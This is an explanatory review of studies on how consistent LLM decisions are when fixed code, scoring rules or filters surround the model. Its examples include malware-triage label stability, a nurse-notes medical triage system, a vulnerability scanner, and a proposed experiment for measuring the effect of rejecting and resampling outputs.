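To measure consistency, Choi ran both methods ten times with three models at a temperature of 0.1. The sample had 30 Windows files and 30 Linux files, and half of the 60 were malicious. One Linux file failed in every run because the evidence about it was too large, which left 59. The table shows how many files got the same result in all ten runs. An alert is a label of "suspicious" or "malicious".

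| Platform and model | Same alert decision: direct | Same alert decision: claims | Same exact label: direct | Same exact label: claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Windows, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 21 of 30 | 20 of 30 | 19 of 30 | 15 of 30 |
| Windows, DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 26 of 30 | 20 of 30 | 19 of 30 | 20 of 30 |
| Windows, GLM-5.2 | 27 of 30 | 19 of 30 | 21 of 30 | 16 of 30 |
| Linux, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 29 of 29 | 26 of 29 | 27 of 29 | 21 of 29 |
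| Linux, DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 25 of 29 | 24 of 29 | 22 of 29 | 19 of 29 |
| Linux, GLM-5.2 | 29 of 29 | 28 of 29 | 24 of 29 | 25 of 29 |

The direct method was more consistent on alerts for every model on both platforms. On exact labels, the claims method was ahead by one file in two of the six rows.

Choi also tested a version of the claims method in which a second model call noted how well the evidence supported each claim. The scoring code ignored these notes, so this version effectively repeated the same experiment. Its alert results differed from those of the first version by up to four files per row, so a gap of one or two files between the methods could easily be chance. The overall difference is less likely to be chance. Across all three models and both platforms, the direct method gave the same alert decision in all ten runs in 157 of 177 cases (89%), compared with 137 (77%) and 130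 (73%) for the two versions of the claims method.

Closeness to a cut-off explains part of the instability. With DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the scores of Windows files whose verdicts changed were a median of 0.28 points from the lower cut-off, compared with 3.40 points for files whose verdicts stayed the same. GLM-5.2 showed a similar pattern. Choi did not find this pattern on Linux, but on both platforms the files whose verdicts changed also varied more in their number of claims and their scores.

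### The difference in accuracy

The claims method was also less accurate. Choi ran the full set of 1,195 files once with each of six models. On files where both methods gave a usable result, the direct method led by 3.7 to 20.9 percentage points. The cut-offs don't explain this gap. When Choi used the correct answers to pick the best lower cut-off, the direct method still led by 2.2 to 16.1 points on a measure that gives benign and malicious files equal weight.

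The result doesn't hold for every model. In older results from Gemma 3 27B, a model its provider has since withdrawn, the claims method led by 16.3 points because the direct method raised alerts on many benign files. The sample also has superficial patterns that make it easier than real triage. On Windows files, a simple classifier using only five features, including file size and whether the file had a digital signature, did better than the six models' average with either method.

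The size of the accuracy gap varied from run to run. In ten repeated runs on 59 files, the direct method was more accurate in all 30 combinations of model and run, but each model's gap varied across runs by 8.4 to 15.2 points, depending on the model. Someone who ran the comparison once would probably have identified the better method but could have been badly wrong about how much better it was.

These results cover one scoring rule, with one set of categories and weights. They don't show what happens when a filter rejects outputs and the system samples again. Both methods retried up to three times when a response didn't fit the required format, so the comparison can't measure the effect of that format filter. The prompts and output formats also differed between the methods, so the scoring rule may not have caused the whole difference. The sample of 59 files is also small for measuring consistency.

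### Replaying stored claims

Choi also reapplied the scoring rule to the stored claims from all the single runs, including those of two models that were no longer available. The code reproduced the original label in all 9,456 cases. This confirms that the same claims always lead to the same label, but the test did not measure whether the model would make the same claims again. When Choi ran the direct method a second time on malicious files, with new model calls, the label matched in 91.8% of 1,759 pairs and the alert decision in 98.0%. The two runs took place at different times, so changes by the providers may have caused some of the mismatches.

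A vendor could truthfully advertise that its decision code is 100% reproducible even if customers get different verdicts on the same file, because the model's output can vary between runs. To judge such a claim, a reader needs to know whether the test called the model again.

Replay also lets an analyst see which claims produced a verdict and test a new rule without paying for new model calls. Choi tested a different scoring rule, the default in the deployed version of the system, and it agreed with the original rule on only 49.5% of the labels. The choice of weights and cut-offs therefore affected the verdicts far more than most people would expect of a technical detail. An analyst can also store a direct verdict, but can't recalculate it under a new policy.

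Fixed rules can also depend too heavily on the details their designers expected. In another experiment, on 182 files and three models, Choi removed the evidence fields the system's rules look for. The share of malicious files that triggered an alert fell by 29.2 percentage points with the claims method and by 10.0 with the direct method. A third method, which used fixed rules without a model, went from detecting 34.1% of malicious files to detecting none.

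The experiment can't separate the effect of the claims from that of the categories or the scoring. The claims method was also more fragile in some tests but not all. Adding harmless-looking material to the evidence lowered detection by 4.4 points with the direct method but had no clear effect with the claims method.

### A medical triage system that became more consistent

Letting fixed code make the decision can also make results more consistent. *ALLMTS* (Janiszewski, Stopa and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that reads a nurse's notes from a telephone call and recommends what the patient should do, from calling an ambulance to staying at home. The model selects one of 314 published guidelines and answers its yes-or-no questions. Fixed code then checks the answers, starting with the most urgent level of care, and the first "yes" determines the recommendation.

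The researchers compared the rule-based filtering system with three simpler systems that used the same model, GPT-5.2. They ran each system ten times on the same 50 scenarios and recorded the urgency level each time.

| System | Urgency changed between runs | Right in all ten runs | Wrong in all ten runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 10 of 50 | 28 | 12 |
| Model with web search | 13 of 50 | 28 | 9 |
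| Model with the guideline's text | 6 of 50 | 43 | 1 |
| Fixed code decides from the model's answers | 3 of 50 | 47 | 0 |

Much of the improvement came from giving the model the guideline to read, which reduced the number of unstable scenarios from ten to six. The fixed rule reduced it to three, but a difference of three scenarios out of 50 could easily be chance. The count also ignores changes between two recommendations at the same level of urgency. This may favor the full system, because it chooses a specific recommendation and then converts it to one of five levels.

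The guidelines' publisher wrote the scenarios and designed each one to test a single question in a single guideline, so they suited the system unusually well. On two sets of cases from other researchers, the system was right only 41% and 58% of the time. Clinical experts judged that those cases lacked the detail needed to reach a decision under the guidelines. Many borderline refund requests have the same problem because the customer doesn't describe the fault in enough detail.

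This result probably differs from Choi's because ALLMTS left the model less room for variation. In MARS, the model decided which claims to make, how many, and how severe each one was, and every choice could move the total across a cut-off. In ALLMTS, the model answered a fixed list of questions, and anything the notes didn't mention counted as "no". Small errors can still add up. If 40 questions come before the one that should decide the case, and the model has a 0.1% chance of wrongly answering "yes" to each, about 4% of runs will give too urgent a recommendation.

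This is a reason for the refund shop to ask the model narrow questions, such as "Does the customer report that the zip fails to close?", instead of asking it to rate the fault from 0 to 10. The shop would still have to test whether the answers are stable on its own requests. ALLMTS doesn't reject and resample answers, so it provides no evidence about that remedy either.

### A fixed filter before a variable judgement

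*The History Is the Detector* (Wu, Eykholt and colleagues, 2026) tested a scanner that looks for new instances of known security flaws. Its rules come from past repairs, and deterministic code finds every place in a program where a rule might apply. A fixed filter then discards the matches that look harmless, and a model judges the rest.

Wu and colleagues scanned an old version of Pillow, a Python library for handling images, ten times with GPT-5 mini. In every run, the code found the same 30,594 matches and the filter removed the same 21,584 of them. After duplicates were removed, the model received the same 8,115 candidates each time. It then reported between 125 and 147 suspected flaws per run. Across the ten runs, it reported 243 different locations, of which only 56 appeared in every run and 55 in only one.

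Judged by the totals alone, the scanner looked fairly consistent, but a single run listed about 55% of the locations that the ten runs found. The filter was perfectly repeatable, but the findings still varied because the model made its judgements after filtering. Wu and colleagues did not repeat the experiment without the filter, so it does not show whether the filter reduced the variation.

Counting all 8,115 candidates makes the scanner look much more stable, since 93.1% got the same verdict in all ten runs. Most candidates were clearly harmless and never caused disagreement. The disagreement was concentrated among the few that someone might act on, much as the shop's was in its borderline refunds.

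A filter that rejected abstentions and sampled again could have recovered at most 26 of the 1,087 missing reports, or about 2%. The ten runs produced 1,343 reports, but would have produced 2,430 if each had reported all 243 locations. In 1,061 of the missing cases, the model had examined the location and judged it harmless. In the other 26 it had abstained, and no reports were missing because of technical failures.

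The model judged candidates in small batches, and verdicts within a batch tended to change together between runs. The 509 candidates that the model classified as flaws in some runs and harmless in others came from only 153 of the 1,345 batches. One judgement about the surrounding code may have decided several verdicts. A shop that asks a model to handle ten refund requests in one call could see the same effect, so it should not treat those ten decisions as independent when calculating margins of error.

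Some findings had several supporting judgements in the same run, for instance because two rules pointed to the same place. Of these, 73.0% appeared in all ten runs, compared with 15.8% of findings with only one supporting judgement. A fixed rule that keeps only findings with at least two supporting judgements could therefore make the reports more consistent, but it might also discard real flaws. Wu and colleagues did not test such a rule.

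The filter's mistakes were also the same in every run. The old version of Pillow contained 21 vulnerabilities that its developers later disclosed and fixed. The code never matched 14 of them, and the filter removed another two, so only five reached the model. The ten runs together reported four of those five, although a typical run reported just one. More runs could recover flaws that the model sometimes misses, but not the two that the filter always removes.

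The experiment covers one program, and the researchers did not confirm the reported flaws by running the code. The experiment measures how much the model's judgements vary, but only the 21 known vulnerabilities give any indication of whether they are right.

### Searching for a direct comparison

A direct test of whether filtering makes decisions more consistent would run one model on the same set of real decisions many times, with and without a filter that rejects and resamples, and compare how often the decisions in each case agree. A short search, mainly for clinical and financial decisions, found no such experiment, though one may exist. Dhage's comparison of the baseline with the harness comes closest, since the harness included checks and retries. But the harness also introduced fixed steps and a restricted choice of tools, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the checks,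 which applied to the tools' output rather than the model's decisions.

*Large Language Models for Structured Clinical Data Analysis* (Dehkalani, Shankaran and colleagues, 2026) describes CLEAR-Med, a system designed to answer questions about the records of 532 newborn babies. A model writes a database query and drafts an answer. Fixed checks and a second model then determine whether the system accepts the draft, sends it back for one repair, or abstains. The researchers tested only the drafting step, asking 25 questions five times each, and it answered 83 of 125 correctly (66%). They plan to test the checks in a later study.

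Every accepted answer provably satisfies the properties that the fixed checks test, provided the checks are sound. This does not guarantee that repeated runs will produce the same answer.

*Auditable Emergency Triage for Maternal and Newborn Care in India* (2026) compared four designs, from a model that gives the emergency verdict itself to one that only extracts symptoms and the patient's circumstances. Results varied much less across three runs of each design than between designs. This suggests that the ranking of the designs is reliable, but not that individual verdicts are. In *Evaluation of a large language model for clinician-facing preoperative cost-communication preparation*, three runs had similar overall scores, but any two runs agreed on only 95.1% to 96.6% of 408 individual classifications.

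The benefit of a filter also depends on how consistent the model already is, which varies widely across clinical studies. *Applications of large language models in tumor boards*, a review of research on cancer treatment decisions, cites a study of 362 breast cancer patients in which 32% of ChatGPT's responses were fully consistent when the researchers repeated the same question. In a study of head and neck cancer, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was consistent every time, so a filter could not have improved its consistency. Both models are old, and the studies used different cases, so the results can't be used to rank the models.

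In finance, *Mechanical Enforcement for LLM Governance* (2026) compares decisions on 300 cases with and without mechanical rules. Accuracy rose from 42% to 91%, and deferrals that contained no useful information became 73% less frequent. But according to the paper, the deferrals issued by code score perfectly by construction, and the model's own deferrals were no better than before. The experiment used deterministic inference with a single seed, so it provides no evidence about consistency between runs.

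*LLM Output Drift* (2025) reports that financial systems produce more consistent outputs when operators fix the random seed, present retrieved documents in a fixed order and constrain outputs to a set format. These measures may well be worth using, but they change what the model reads or how it writes, whereas a filter rejects finished responses.

*Same Prompt, Different Outcomes* (2026) provides indirect evidence about the inconsistency that remains after format filtering. The researchers had models carry out the same data analysis ten times in each configuration. They excluded runs that produced no output, much as a format filter would, and some of the remaining runs still gave different results at temperature 0. The estimates fell into clusters. This suggests that, depending on how it prepared the data, the model followed one of several routes through the analysis, each of which can produce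 a well-formed number.

### How to run the missing experiment

A fair test should apply both versions of the system to the same stored responses, because responses also vary by chance from run to run. *Measurement Boundaries in LLM Financial Agent Evaluation* (2026), a study of 900 runs, compared two simulated markets for trading agents, one that completes every order at once and one that delays orders and limits their size. The researchers first compared separate runs in the two markets. Of the pairs whose responses eventually differed, 61% already differed at the first response, before the market could have affected the agent. Those early differences came from ordinary variation between samples. The researchers therefore replayed each stored series of responses through both markets, so that only the market changed.

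The same method works for a filter with silent retries. For each request, the researchers would store a few hundred raw responses and divide them at random into groups of four. Each group's first response gives the raw decision, and its first response to pass the rules gives the filtered decision. If none passes, the fallback applies. The researchers could then use the same responses to calculate pairwise agreement with and without the filter.

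The experiment would also need more cases than the 50 in ALLMTS or the 59 in MARS. If decisions changed between runs on 20% of cases without a filter and 12% with one, researchers testing the two systems on different cases would need about 325 cases per system to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. Testing both systems on the same cases would usually reduce that number, by an amount that depends on how many decisions the filter makes stable and how many it makes unstable.
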